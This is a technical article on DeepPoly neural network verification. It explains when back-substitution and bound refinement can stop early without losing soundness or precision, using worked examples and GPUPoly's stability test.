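# When to stop refining in DeepPoly-style neural network verification: effects on precision and runtime

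## What does DeepPoly compute, and what can be stopped?

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves how a network behaves on every input in some region. Testing can find an input on which a network fails, but it cannot show that no such input exists, which is often what people want to know about a network that reads medical scans or steers a car.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, now one of the most widely used methods for proofs of this sort. For each neuron, DeepPoly computes a lower and an upper limit that hold for every input in the region. Tighter limits make it possible to prove more, but they take longer to compute. Anyone who runs DeepPoly therefore has to decide how much tightening is worth the extra time, or accept a default.

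### The verification problem

The property people most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same label to every image made by changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε. These images form a box around the original. People study robustness because of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that still change the network's answer. The box contains too many images to check one by one. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

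A classifier has one output per label and picks the largest, so label k beats a rival label j over the whole box exactly when the minimum of output k minus output j is above zero. Finding that minimum is NP-hard, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete*, and exact methods become slow on large networks. But a positive lower bound on the minimum is enough for a proof.

DeepPoly gets such a number by over-approximation. It computes a set that contains every value the network can produce on the box, and usually some that it cannot. If every value in this set satisfies the property, so does the network. If some values violate the property, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any of them.

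A verification question has three possible answers. "Proved" means the property holds on the whole region. "Refuted" means the verifier has found a counterexample, an actual input in the region that breaks the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. DeepPoly by itself returns only "proved" or "unknown", so it is an incomplete verifier. A complete verifier decides every question given enough time, and often uses a fast incomplete method internally to discard cases, as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*.

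A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, but a sound verifier may still prove very few properties. Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepPoly on a nine-layer MNIST network with 97 correctly classified test images. It proved 92 of them robust at ε = 0.005, 67 at ε = 0.01 and 2 at ε = 0.03. The verified fraction, which is the share of tested properties that a verifier proves, therefore fell from 95% to 2%. Some of the other 95 images may well be robust at the largest ε, but DeepPoly's bounds were too loose to prove it.

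VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, penalizes wrong answers but not unfinished ones. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. One false "proved" therefore cancels the points from fifteen correct proofs, whereas giving up forfeits at most 10 points. Each problem also has a time limit, so a verifier that runs out of time tightening one bound gets the same zero as one that gave up immediately.

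These guarantees apply to the network as a mathematical function. Singh and colleagues round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the verifier's own rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that DeepPoly wrongly certified 96% robust accuracy for a network with a backdoor that exploits 32-bit arithmetic.

### Four bounds for every neuron

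DeepPoly first splits each hidden neuron into two nodes, then works through the network from input to output. The affine node computes a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant. The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") node then applies max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. DeepPoly also has rules for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling nodes.

DeepPoly attaches four bounds to each node x. Two are numbers, l and u, with l ≤ x ≤ u over the whole region. The other two are linear expressions, L and U, in the values of earlier nodes, with L ≤ x ≤ U. Using only the numbers would be interval arithmetic, which takes little compute but gives very loose bounds. Most of the method's precision comes from the linear expressions, because they record how nodes depend on one another.

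For an affine node x = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, both linear bounds equal the defining expression:

L = U = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

This step loses nothing. The numeric bounds l and u take more work, and back-substitution exists to find them.

For a ReLU node y = max(0, x), the rule depends on the numeric bounds l and u of its input x:

- If u ≤ 0, the input is never positive, so y = 0 and all four bounds are 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the input is never negative, so y = x. Both linear bounds are x, and the numeric bounds are l and u.
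- If l < 0 < u, no single line fits, and DeepPoly encloses the bent graph of the function between two lines: λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ equal to 0 or 1.

A ReLU neuron is stable if its input provably keeps one sign over the region, and unstable otherwise. Two lines bound an unstable neuron's output and form its linear relaxation. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), the ends of the ReLU graph over the input interval [l, u]. In a ReLU network, all the imprecision enters at unstable neurons.

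Both values of λ give a valid lower line, and Singh and colleagues choose the one that leaves less area between it and the upper line. The area is ½·u·(u − l) with λ = 0 and ½·(−l)·(u − l) with λ = 1, so they choose λ = 0 when u ≤ −l. Keeping both lower lines would be tighter, but a sum of p unstable neurons with positive weights would then have 2ᵖ lower bounds, and the analysis would become intractable after a few layers.

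*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why the width of [l, u] matters. A narrow interval may show that the neuron is stable, in which case it needs no relaxation. If the neuron stays unstable, a narrower interval still gives a thinner triangle. A loose interval in an early layer therefore loosens the bounds in every later layer, which is why DeepPoly also works to tighten the bounds of neurons that are not part of the property being verified.

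In the 2019 experiments, DeepPoly proved 69% of the robustness properties on a nine-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.01, while DeepZ, an earlier method that represents dependencies differently, proved 46%. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on that network.

### Back-substitution, step by step

DeepPoly computes the lower bound l of an affine node by starting from the node's linear expression and alternating between concretisation and substitution.

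Concretisation turns the current expression into a number by inserting the known bounds of the neurons it mentions. The sign of each coefficient decides which bound to insert. For a minimum, the worst case is that a neuron with a positive coefficient sits at its lower bound and one with a negative coefficient at its upper bound. So the expression c + Σ aⱼxⱼ becomes

c + Σ max(aⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + Σ min(aⱼ, 0)·uⱼ.

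This number is a candidate bound.

Substitution moves the expression back by one layer. It follows the same sign rule but inserts linear bounds in place of numbers:

c + Σ max(aⱼ, 0)·Lⱼ + Σ min(aⱼ, 0)·Uⱼ.

After collecting terms, DeepPoly has an expression in the neurons of the previous layer. It concretises this expression too, substitutes again, and repeats this until only input variables remain. It computes the upper bound u the same way, with lower and upper swapped throughout.

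Going further back can help because neurons in the same layer share inputs. Concretising x5 + x6 immediately treats x5 and x6 as if both could reach their maximum on the same input. When the sum is rewritten in terms of the inputs, some terms may cancel, which lowers the bound. The bound can also rise, because each pass through an unstable neuron adds that neuron's relaxation error.

For this reason, implementations keep the best candidate. Müller and colleagues take the smallest upper candidate, and Zhong and colleagues record the largest lower and smallest upper candidates as they go. The formal definition in the 2019 paper instead carries the substitution through to the end and uses the final value. The difference matters for stopping because a verifier that keeps the best candidate can halt at any step with the best bound it has found so far, and another step can never make that bound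 worse.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly on a network with two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues use it again. The inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]. The other neurons are:

- x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2
- x5 = max(0, x3) and x6 = max(0, x4)
- x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6
- x9 = max(0, x7) and x10 = max(0, x8)
- x11 = x9 + x10 + 1

Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so x5 and x6 are unstable. Their upper lines are x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. For the lower lines the two areas tie, since u = −l = 2, and the two papers break the tie differently. The 2019 paper takes λ = 0. Zhong and colleagues take λ = 1, which gives x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, and they record 0 as the numeric lower bound of both neurons because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. (The 2019 definition would pair a lower line of slope 1 with the weaker numeric bound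 l, so that the numeric box contains everything the lines allow. Zero is still true of every real run of the network.)

The choice λ = 1 makes for the more instructive example. With it, the calculation for x7 goes like this:

| Neurons in the expression | Lower expression | Lower candidate | Upper expression | Upper candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5, x6 | x5 + x6 | 0 | x5 + x6 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | x3 + x4 | −4 | 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 | 4 |
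| x1, x2 | 2·x1 | −2 | x1 + 2 | 3 |

Each of x5 and x6 is at most 2, so the first candidate for the upper bound of x5 + x6 is 4. Substituting their upper lines gives 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2, which is still 4 when x3 and x4 are both 2, so this step doesn't improve the bound. Replacing x3 with x1 + x2 and x4 with x1 − x2 cancels x2 and leaves x1 + 2, which is at most 3.

The first candidate for the lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0. Substituting the lower lines gives x3 + x4, and bounding each term separately by −2 gives a second candidate of −4. But x3 and x4 cannot both be −2, and the last substitution accounts for this by giving x3 + x4 = 2·x1, which is at least −2. The first candidate is still the highest, so DeepPoly's resulting bounds for x7 are [0, 3].

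The true range of x7 is [0, 2], so a third of DeepPoly's interval is spurious. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs output 1, so x7 = 2, and no input gives more.

The lower bound decides what happens next. Because it is 0, x9 is stable and equals x7 exactly. A verifier that kept only the final number, −2, would have to treat x9 as unstable and relax it. (With λ = 0 the problem does not arise, because all three lower candidates are 0.)

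In x8 = x5 − x6, x6 has a negative coefficient, so the lower candidate uses the lower bound of x5 and the upper bound of x6, which gives 0 − 2 = −2. The upper candidate is 2 − 0 = 2. Substituting further improves neither, so x8 lies in [−2, 2] and x10 is unstable.

The original network has a second output, x12 = x10, and the robustness question is whether x11 always exceeds x12. DeepPoly checks this by adding one more affine node for the difference x11 − x12, in which x10 cancels and leaves x9 + 1. This equals x7 + 1, which lies in [1, 4], so the difference is always positive and the property is proved. Separate bounds on the two outputs would not be enough, because a lower bound of 1 on x11 and an upper bound of 2 on x12 only show that the difference is at least −1.

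### What back-substitution costs

Suppose a network has n affine layers with at most N neurons each. When DeepPoly bounds all the neurons of layer k together, their coefficients with respect to an earlier layer form an N × N matrix. Moving back through an affine layer multiplies this matrix by that layer's N × N weight matrix, which takes O(N³) operations. Moving back through a ReLU layer only rescales the coefficients, which takes O(N²). Layer k has k − 1 affine layers before it, so bounding it takes O(k·N³) operations. Summing k from 1 to n gives a factor of about n²/2, so the total is O(n²·N³), as both Zhong and colleagues and Müller and colleagues state.

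Back-substitution takes far more computation than any other part of the analysis. Once l and u are in memory, setting up a ReLU relaxation takes constant time per neuron, and concretising the expressions of a whole layer takes about N² operations per step. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, running one input takes about 10 million multiplications. Back-substituting every layer to the input takes 45 matrix products of a billion multiplications each for the lower bounds alone.

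The n is squared because DeepPoly runs a separate back-substitution for every layer. No layer can skip this step, at least in the basic method, because each ReLU relaxation needs numeric bounds on its input before later layers can use the relaxation. Backpropagation, which is used to train networks, also runs backwards through the layers, but it usually starts only once, from the output. DeepPoly also starts from intermediate layers, which typically have far more neurons than the output layer.

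In practice, DeepPoly can be extremely slow. When Zhong and colleagues ran it on a 24-core CPU, it took about 41 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, a network with 18 layers and 558,000 neurons. GPUPoly, an implementation for graphics processors by Müller and colleagues, handles a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds, partly because it uses a stopping rule that loses no precision. A newer system, Scepter, completes DeepPoly on networks with 2.94 million and 13.6 million neurons. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) compared Scepter with other DeepPoly implementations, none of which finished on either network.

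Stopping rules are still useful at this speed, because verifiers use the time they save to compute more bounds. For example, the Scepter paper reports an experiment that split input regions into smaller pieces, analysed each piece with DeepPoly and allowed 25 seconds per problem. Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out when it used an older DeepPoly implementation.

### Three loops, and why halting them is safe

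A modern verifier built around DeepPoly can contain three nested loops. The innermost loop performs back-substitution for one neuron or one layer at a time. The middle loop repeatedly refines the relaxations, as α-CROWN does by adjusting the slopes λ with gradient steps. Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with zero iterations. The outermost loop is case splitting, or branch and bound, which divides an undecided problem into parts and computes new bounds for each.

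The 2019 paper that introduced DeepPoly notes that a user can stop back-substitution, the innermost loop, at a chosen layer, or carry it through to the input for only some of the neurons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) shows that in ConstraintFlow, a language for specifying verifiers, the stop condition is an explicit argument of the back-substitution instruction.

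Back-substitution can stop at any step and remain sound because every candidate bound is valid. To see this for a lower bound, fix any input in the region and give every neuron its actual value. The expression c + Σ aⱼxⱼ initially equals the value of the neuron being bounded. Each substitution replaces xⱼ with Lⱼ where aⱼ is positive and with Uⱼ where aⱼ is negative. Since Lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ Uⱼ, neither replacement can increase the expression, so however many steps are taken, it never exceeds the neuron's value. Concretisation cannot increase it either, for the same reason. Every candidate is therefore a true lower bound, and so is the largest of them. The 2019 correctness proof for the affine rule uses this induction.

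A looser interval may widen the bounds in later layers, but those bounds also remain valid, because the ReLU lines are correct for any interval [l, u] that contains the neuron's true values.

The refinement loop can be stopped after any step, even one that loosened the bounds, and the relaxation will still be valid. The line λx lies on or below max(0, x) for every λ between 0 and 1, because λx ≤ x when x is positive and λx ≤ 0 when x is negative. As Xu and colleagues observe, the choice of slope within that range affects how tight the bounds are but not whether they are correct.

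With case splitting, the parts together cover the whole region, so the smallest of their lower bounds is a lower bound for the region, however many splits the verifier has made. This minimum must include the unfinished parts. If the verifier stops while some part still has a negative bound, the smallest bound is negative and the answer is "unknown". *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) stops its complete verifier early and uses the bound it has reached.

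Stopping early can therefore change a verdict only from "proved" to "unknown". In the small network, the statement x7 ≤ 3.5 is true, and full back-substitution proves it with an upper bound of 3. Stopping one step earlier gives a bound of 4, so the answer is "unknown". The statement x7 ≤ 2.5 is also true, but even full back-substitution leaves it unknown. The statement x7 ≤ 1.5 is false, and DeepPoly cannot prove it at any stopping point because every upper bound it computes is at least 2. Refuting it requires a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

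Proving the robustness property of the same network requires only the lower bound x7 ≥ 0, which DeepPoly had before the first substitution, so both substitution steps for x7 were unnecessary. If DeepPoly had stopped before them, the interval would have been [0, 4] for x7 and [1, 5] for the difference between the outputs, and the proof would still have succeeded.

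## Does every further step of back-substitution tighten the bound?

A single neuron's candidate bound doesn't always tighten with each further step of back-substitution. It can stay flat for several steps, get worse, recover, or improve only at the last layer, so stopping once progress seems to have ended can miss later improvements. In their 2025 paper on compiling ConstraintFlow programs, Singh and colleagues write that each additional step "tightens the bound", which is reasonable only as a description of the trend over a whole network.

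### The upper bound of x11

The first output of the small example network is x11 = x9 + x10 + 1. With x7 in [0, 3] and x8 in [−2, 2], x9 equals x7 and x10 has the upper line 0.5·x8 + 1. Bounding x11 from above then takes four substitutions:

| Neurons in the expression | Upper expression | Upper candidate |
|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 6 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 6 |
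| x3, x4 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 6 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

The first three substitutions do not tighten the bound; it tightens only when back-substitution reaches the input layer. The true maximum is 5. When x5 is at least as large as x6, the output equals 2·x5 + 1, and x5 never exceeds 2, so the output is at most 5. Otherwise the output equals x5 + x6 + 1, which is at most 3. The output is exactly 5 at x1 = x2 = 1.

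Full back-substitution proves that x11 is always below 5.8. If back-substitution for x11 stops even one layer earlier, the upper bound is 6, so the result is "unknown".

Some steps still leave the bound unchanged when the other neurons stop early too. Suppose a depth limit p stops every back-substitution in the network after p layers, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. With p = 0 or 1, the upper bound on x7 is 4 instead of 3, and the bound on x11 is 7. The bound on x11 is 6 with p = 2 or 3, and reaches 5.5 only with p = 4.

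The lower candidates for x11 are more erratic. If the lower lines have slope 1, as in the version of the example that Zhong and colleagues use, the expressions are x9 + x10 + 1, x7 + x8 + 1, 2·x5 + 1, 2·x3 + 1 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1. Their minimums are 1, −1, 1, −3 and −3. The candidate falls, recovers fully and then falls further than before. The first value, 1, happens to be the true minimum. (With slope 0, all five candidates are 1.)

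### Why the gain comes last

As with x7, the delay arises because concretisation bounds each term separately. In 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4, it sets x3 and x4 both to 2. No input does this, because x3 = 2 requires x1 = x2 = 1, and then x4 = 0. But nothing in the expression records the connection. It only appears once both terms refer to the same variables:

0.75·(x1 + x2) + 0.25·(x1 − x2) = x1 + 0.5·x2

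Taken separately, the two x2 terms contribute up to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. In one expression they partly cancel, so x2 contributes at most 0.5. This difference of 0.5 accounts for the drop from 6 to 5.5.

Only substitutions through an affine layer can merge terms in this way. A ReLU step replaces each neuron with the single neuron that feeds it, so in a layered network no terms merge. The step cannot tighten the bounds either. The upper line passes through the point (u, u), so at the largest input it gives u, the upper bound the neuron already had. The lower line gives the old lower bound at best. The ReLU steps, which make up half of the steps in a ReLU network, therefore never improve a candidate bound.

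Singh and colleagues use this in SkipPoly, a variant of DeepPoly that refers to neurons two layers back instead of one. In their 2025 experiments, SkipPoly matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16 of them.

An affine step can merge terms without tightening the bound. Rewriting x7 and x8 in terms of x5 and x6 gives x6 a coefficient of 1 from x7 and −0.5 from x8, which add up to 0.5. Before this step, the candidate is 6, using the upper bound of 3 that x7 got from its own back-substitution. With only the crude upper bound of 4 on x7, the candidate would have been 7, and merging would have lowered it to 6. But the expression in x5 and x6 no longer uses the bound of 3, which offsets the improvement of 1 from merging, so the candidate stays at 6.

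So the expression can change even when the bound does not. The four expressions with a maximum of 6 are all different, and the last one cancels at the next step.

The order of substitution also affects the bound. To save time, Zhong and colleagues store bounds on x7 and x8 in terms of the inputs and insert these directly when they analyse x11. The result is 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5, which is at most 6, no better than the first candidate even though it reaches the input layer. The stored bound for x7 replaces x6 with its upper line, and the stored bound for x8, where x6 has a minus sign, replaces it with its lower line, so the sum uses both lines for the same neuron. Substituting layer by layer avoids this because it combines the two x6 terms before replacing x6 with either line. *ConstraintFlow* allows for such effects by letting users set the order of substitution separately from the stopping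 condition, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) notes that the order affects precision too.

The input layer has one more advantage when the region is not a box. Le and colleagues give the formula for a ball of radius ε around x₀, measured in the p-norm. The maximum of A·x + b over the ball is

A·x₀ + ε‖A‖_q + b, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

This is exact for the expression because it accounts for the inputs not all being extreme at once. For instance, x1 + 0.5·x2 is at most 1.5 on the square [−1, 1]², but at most √1.25 ≈ 1.12 on the disc of radius 1 inside it. Interval bounds on hidden neurons cannot express such a constraint, so the last step may bring a gain that could not be predicted from earlier candidates.

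### A convergence test on this sequence

A convergence test is a stopping rule that halts back-substitution once k steps in a row have stalled, where k is called the patience. A step stalls if it improves the bound by less than a tolerance δ > 0. For an upper bound, step s stalls if bₛ₋₁ − bₛ < δ, where bₛ is the best candidate after s substitutions.

For x11, the first three steps each improve the bound by exactly zero, so they stall at every tolerance. Making δ smaller cannot help. Everything depends on the patience:

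| Patience k | Substitutions before halting | Bound on x11 | x11 < 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | unknown |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | unknown |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | unknown |
| 4 or more | 4 (reaches the input) | 5.5 | proved |

A patience of 3 is the worst of these settings because it performs three substitutions that don't tighten the bound and stops before the one that does. A patience of 4 gets the right answer only because the input is four substitutions away. The test never stops back-substitution early at that setting, so it saves no work.

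Patience 1 has a more basic defect if the test runs after every substitution. The first substitution for a hidden or output neuron goes through a ReLU layer, which can never improve the candidate, so the test would stop there for every neuron in every layered ReLU network. Comparing candidates only after affine layers removes this defect, but the sequence for x11 then becomes 6, 6, 5.5, and patience 1 still stops at 6.

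No fixed patience is safe for all networks. We can insert layers after x5 and x6 that copy their values. The copies are never negative, so their ReLUs are stable and the network computes the same function. Each extra layer adds two steps at which the candidate for x11 is 6. With fifty extra layers, the candidate stays at 6 for 103 steps, so a patience of 100 stops back-substitution before the candidate drops to 5.5 at the input. This network is contrived, but adding enough layers in the same way would make any fixed patience stop too early.

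Stopping when a substitution leaves the bound unchanged is sometimes right. With lower lines of slope 0, the successive upper candidates are 2, 2 and 2 for x8, and 4, 4 and 3 for x7. The first substitution improves neither bound, but the second lowers the bound for x7 to 3. The bound for x8 cannot be tightened, because the input x1 = x2 = 1 makes x8 equal 2. Two equal candidates therefore do not show whether another substitution would help, but running the network on a well-chosen input can show that no tighter bound exists for x8.

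### Stability proves something in a loop

Convergence tests make sense in other parts of program analysis. DeepPoly is an instance of abstract interpretation, a general theory of over-approximating what programs do, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. Ordinary programs have loops, which an analyser handles by iterating until its result stops changing.

*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives the example of a program that sets A to 0 and adds 1 to it while A is below 100. The analyser keeps an interval for the value of A at the top of the loop. This interval is [0, 0] on the first iteration, [0, 1] on the second, and so on up to [0, 100] on iteration 101. Iteration 102 gives [0, 100] again.

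At that point the analysis has proved that A never leaves [0, 100], however long the program runs. The starting value lies in that interval, and a pass through the loop takes every value in the interval to a value in it, so the claim follows by induction. Miné's *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* gives the general form of this argument. The result doesn't have to be exactly stable, as long as applying the program's steps again produces nothing outside it.

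The induction works because the loop applies the same operation each time and each iteration depends only on the previous interval. If two successive intervals are equal, so are all later ones. In back-substitution, each step uses the weights of a different layer, and the next candidate depends on the whole expression, not just its maximum, which is the current candidate. Equal candidates can come from different expressions, as in the table for x11.

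Back-substitution also ends once it reaches the input, whether or not the bound has stopped changing, so there is no limit for the bound to approach. Singh and colleagues (2019) describe the networks they analyse as programs without loops. A neuron in the k-th affine layer needs exactly 2(k − 1) substitutions to reach the input (two for x7 and four for x11).

Stopping early can also make the result of Miné's analysis wrong. After 51 iterations the interval is [0, 50], but A later reaches 100. An analyser must therefore wait until the interval is stable, or force stability by widening it, before reporting a bound. Back-substitution gives a valid bound from its first candidate onwards, so it doesn't need stability, and a user can't tell from a stable bound how much tighter it could become.

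Some neural networks do contain loops, and for these a stability test makes sense. A monotone operator deep equilibrium model, or monDEQ, applies one layer repeatedly until its internal state settles, then computes its output from that state. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) verify such models by iterating on sets of states. Once an iteration produces a set that lies inside the previous one, they can prove that the new set contains every state in which the model could settle. They then keep iterating, because further iterations remain sound and give much tighter sets in practice. Even for these models, then, the test establishes soundness but doesn't show how much more precision is possible.

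### One neuron and the average of many

Plots of precision against depth often look smooth, which makes convergence tests seem more reasonable than they are. Zhong and colleagues, for example, measured the width of the output intervals at different depths and found that the gains shrank as depth increased. But each point on their curves is an average over input images, perturbation sizes and output neurons, so the curves don't show whether an individual bound tightens smoothly.

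Averages of this kind can decline steadily even when no single neuron's bound does. For example, four neurons might each start with an upper bound of 6 that falls to 5.5 at a different one of the four affine layers behind them and doesn't change at the others. The average bound then falls steadily from 6 to 5.875, 5.75, 5.625 and 5.5. But a test with patience 1 applied to each neuron separately would leave three of the four bounds at 6, because only one improves at the first step.

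If the average bound levels off as back-substitution goes deeper, that is good evidence that most neurons have little left to gain, and someone choosing one setting for a whole network may reasonably act on it. But a particular neuron may still gain a lot. A robustness proof depends on the lower bounds of a few output differences, and one of these may still tighten substantially.

### How a loose bound affects later layers

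Stopping back-substitution early can loosen the bound on the neuron being analyzed. If that neuron feeds a ReLU, the ReLU's linear bounds can also become looser, which can loosen the bounds in later layers.

A ReLU input x with bounds −2 and 2 has the upper line 0.5·x + 1. If the upper bound is 4 instead, the line becomes 4(x + 2)/6, or about 0.67·x + 1.33. At x = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2, the first line allows 2 and the second allows 2.67. The looser bound can also change the lower line. Here, DeepPoly's area rule selects slope 1 instead of 0, so the lower line drops from 0 to −2 at x = −2.

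In the example network, x8 is such an input. Its first upper candidate is already 2, but suppose that it had been left at 4. Then x10 would have the looser upper line, and the candidates for x11 would be 8, 8, 6.33, 6.33 and 6. Even full back-substitution of x11 would end at

x1 + 0.67·x2 + 4.33 ≤ 6,

and the property x11 < 5.8 would be unknown. The extra work on x11 cannot repair the bound on x8, because back-substitution reads the earlier lines as they are and never redraws them.

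A loose upper bound on x7 does not cause this problem, because x9 is stable and equals x7 whatever that bound is. If the upper bound on x7 had stopped at 4 instead of 3, the successive candidates for the upper bound on x11 would be 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5.5, starting higher but ending at the same value.

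## Which neurons can stop early at no loss of precision?

Back-substitution for a neuron can stop once its bounds show that the ReLU it feeds is stable, because a stable ReLU needs no relaxation. In the example network, x7 could therefore keep its looser upper bound without changing the final bound on x11.

GPUPoly (Müller et al., 2021) stops refining a neuron's bounds once zero no longer lies strictly between its lower bound l and its upper bound u. The neuron's ReLU is then stable, and its linear bounds don't depend on l or u, so tightening those values further would not change them. The linear bounds of an unstable ReLU depend on both values, so further refinement may still improve precision.

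One bound is enough to settle a neuron. Once the verifier knows that l ≥ 0, it can abandon the upper bound too.

The test also works outside DeepPoly. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) applies it to mixed-integer programming, a slower and more exact way of bounding neurons. The solver stops maximising a neuron's value if the upper bound reaches zero, and stops minimising it if the lower bound exceeds zero.

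Whether a neuron can stop early without losing precision depends on its activation function. Under the 2019 rules of Singh and colleagues, the lines for a sigmoid or tanh neuron change whenever l or u changes, so the verifier cannot use the signs of these bounds to decide when to stop. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, does allow a similar early stop. If the lower bound of one input exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output equals that input exactly, and tightening any of those bounds would not improve the relaxation.

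Bound computations find some stable neurons but miss others, because deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard, as *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves. The problem is this hard because a ReLU could be attached to the output of a network, and deciding whether that ReLU is stable is then as hard as determining the sign of the output. For example, a neuron equal to x7 − 2.5 is always negative, but DeepPoly would treat it as unstable even after full back-substitution.

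### How GPUPoly applies the test

GPUPoly checks for stable neurons before back-substitution by running forward interval analysis on each affine layer. This analysis computes the layer's numeric bounds from those of the previous layer. For x7 and x8 it gives [0, 4] and [−2, 2]. The pass is fast, and Müller and colleagues give its time complexity as O(LN²) for L layers of N neurons.

GPUPoly removes stable neurons from the back-substitution. Each neuron has one row in the coefficient matrix, so with r rows left and N neurons per layer, a step back through an affine layer takes about r·N² multiplications. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and 900 of the neurons being refined are stable, removing them cuts each step back toward the input from a billion multiplications to 100 million.

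GPUPoly then repeats the test at intervals during back-substitution. It concretises the remaining rows and removes any whose candidate bound shows that the neuron is stable. Checking directly after a ReLU step would not identify any more stable neurons, because ReLU steps never improve a candidate bound. For neurons that remain unstable, back-substitution continues to the input, as in ordinary DeepPoly.

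In the example network, GPUPoly's test removes x7 immediately and keeps x8, which halves the computation for the layer. The stability test doesn't apply to the output x11 because x11 feeds no ReLU, so its back-substitution runs to the input and gives a bound of 5.5.

For the output differences in a robustness proof, back-substitution can likewise stop once the lower bound is positive.

### What exactly stays the same

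Stopping x7 early leaves x7 and x9 with the interval [0, 4] instead of [0, 3], so the result is less precise for anyone who needs the range of x7 itself.

The ReLU lines stay the same, so every expression that back-substitution builds from them does too. When an expression reaches the input, the verifier concretises it with the input region, which no stopping rule affects. The last candidate is therefore the same as without early stopping, as long as the lines in all earlier layers are the same.

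If unstable neurons take their bounds from the last candidate, the stability test doesn't change those bounds, so their ReLUs get the same lines. The same holds in each later layer, so the output bounds and the verdict don't change either.

The condition can fail in a verifier that keeps the best candidate from any layer, because an earlier candidate may be the best one and may use the loose bounds of a stopped neuron. To see this, add a neuron y = x9 − x10 to the example network and use the version with lower lines of slope 1. The lower line for x10 is then x10 ≥ x8, and its numeric lower bound is 0. The upper candidates for y are:

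| Neurons in the expression | Upper expression | Candidate with x7 in [0, 3] | Candidate with x7 in [0, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 − x10 | 3 | 4 |
| x7, x8 | x7 − x8 | 5 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 2·x6 | 4 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | x4 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x1, x2 | x1 − x2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |

Stopping x7 early raises the best candidate from 3 to 4, although the last candidate is 4 in both columns. A verifier that keeps the best candidate would therefore prove y < 3.5 if it finished x7, but would answer "unknown" if it stopped x7 early.

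Stopping these neurons early never loosens the bounds computed at the input layer, and it usually doesn't loosen the best bounds found along the way. If a proof fails narrowly, the verifier can recover any lost precision by finishing the neurons it skipped, which takes no more computation than finishing them in the first place.

### How much time GPUPoly saves

The savings depend mostly on how many neurons are stable, which depends on how the network was trained. For ResNet18, for example, Müller and colleagues report a median of 397 seconds per image when the network was trained with PGD and 16.9 milliseconds when it was trained with DiffAI, a difference of about 23,000 times.

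Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds adversarial examples by following gradients, and PGD training teaches the network to classify them correctly. DiffAI makes a network easy to verify by training it on bounds that a verifier computes. DiffAI networks have fewer unstable neurons than normally trained ones, according to *Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on GPUPoly.

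The two medians also come from different perturbation sizes, ε = 1/500 for PGD and ε = 8/255 for DiffAI. The DiffAI network was much faster to verify even though each pixel could vary about 16 times as much, and larger regions usually make more neurons unstable. But the DiffAI version of ResNet18 was less accurate, classifying 193 of 500 test images correctly in the 2020 experiments, compared with 419 for the PGD version.

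On PGD networks, the test stops too few neurons early to make a meaningful difference to runtime. Müller and colleagues state in a poster that GPUPoly has "the same runtime as DeepPoly" on these networks. They presumably mean DeepPoly on the same hardware, because in the 2020 experiments the CPU version ran for more than two hours on a single image with the PGD ResNet18 and was stopped before it finished.

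Runtimes on robustly trained networks have a long tail. Interval analysis settles nearly all neurons for most images, but an image that leaves many neurons unstable can need far more back-substitution, so the slowest images can take much longer than the median of 16.9 milliseconds.

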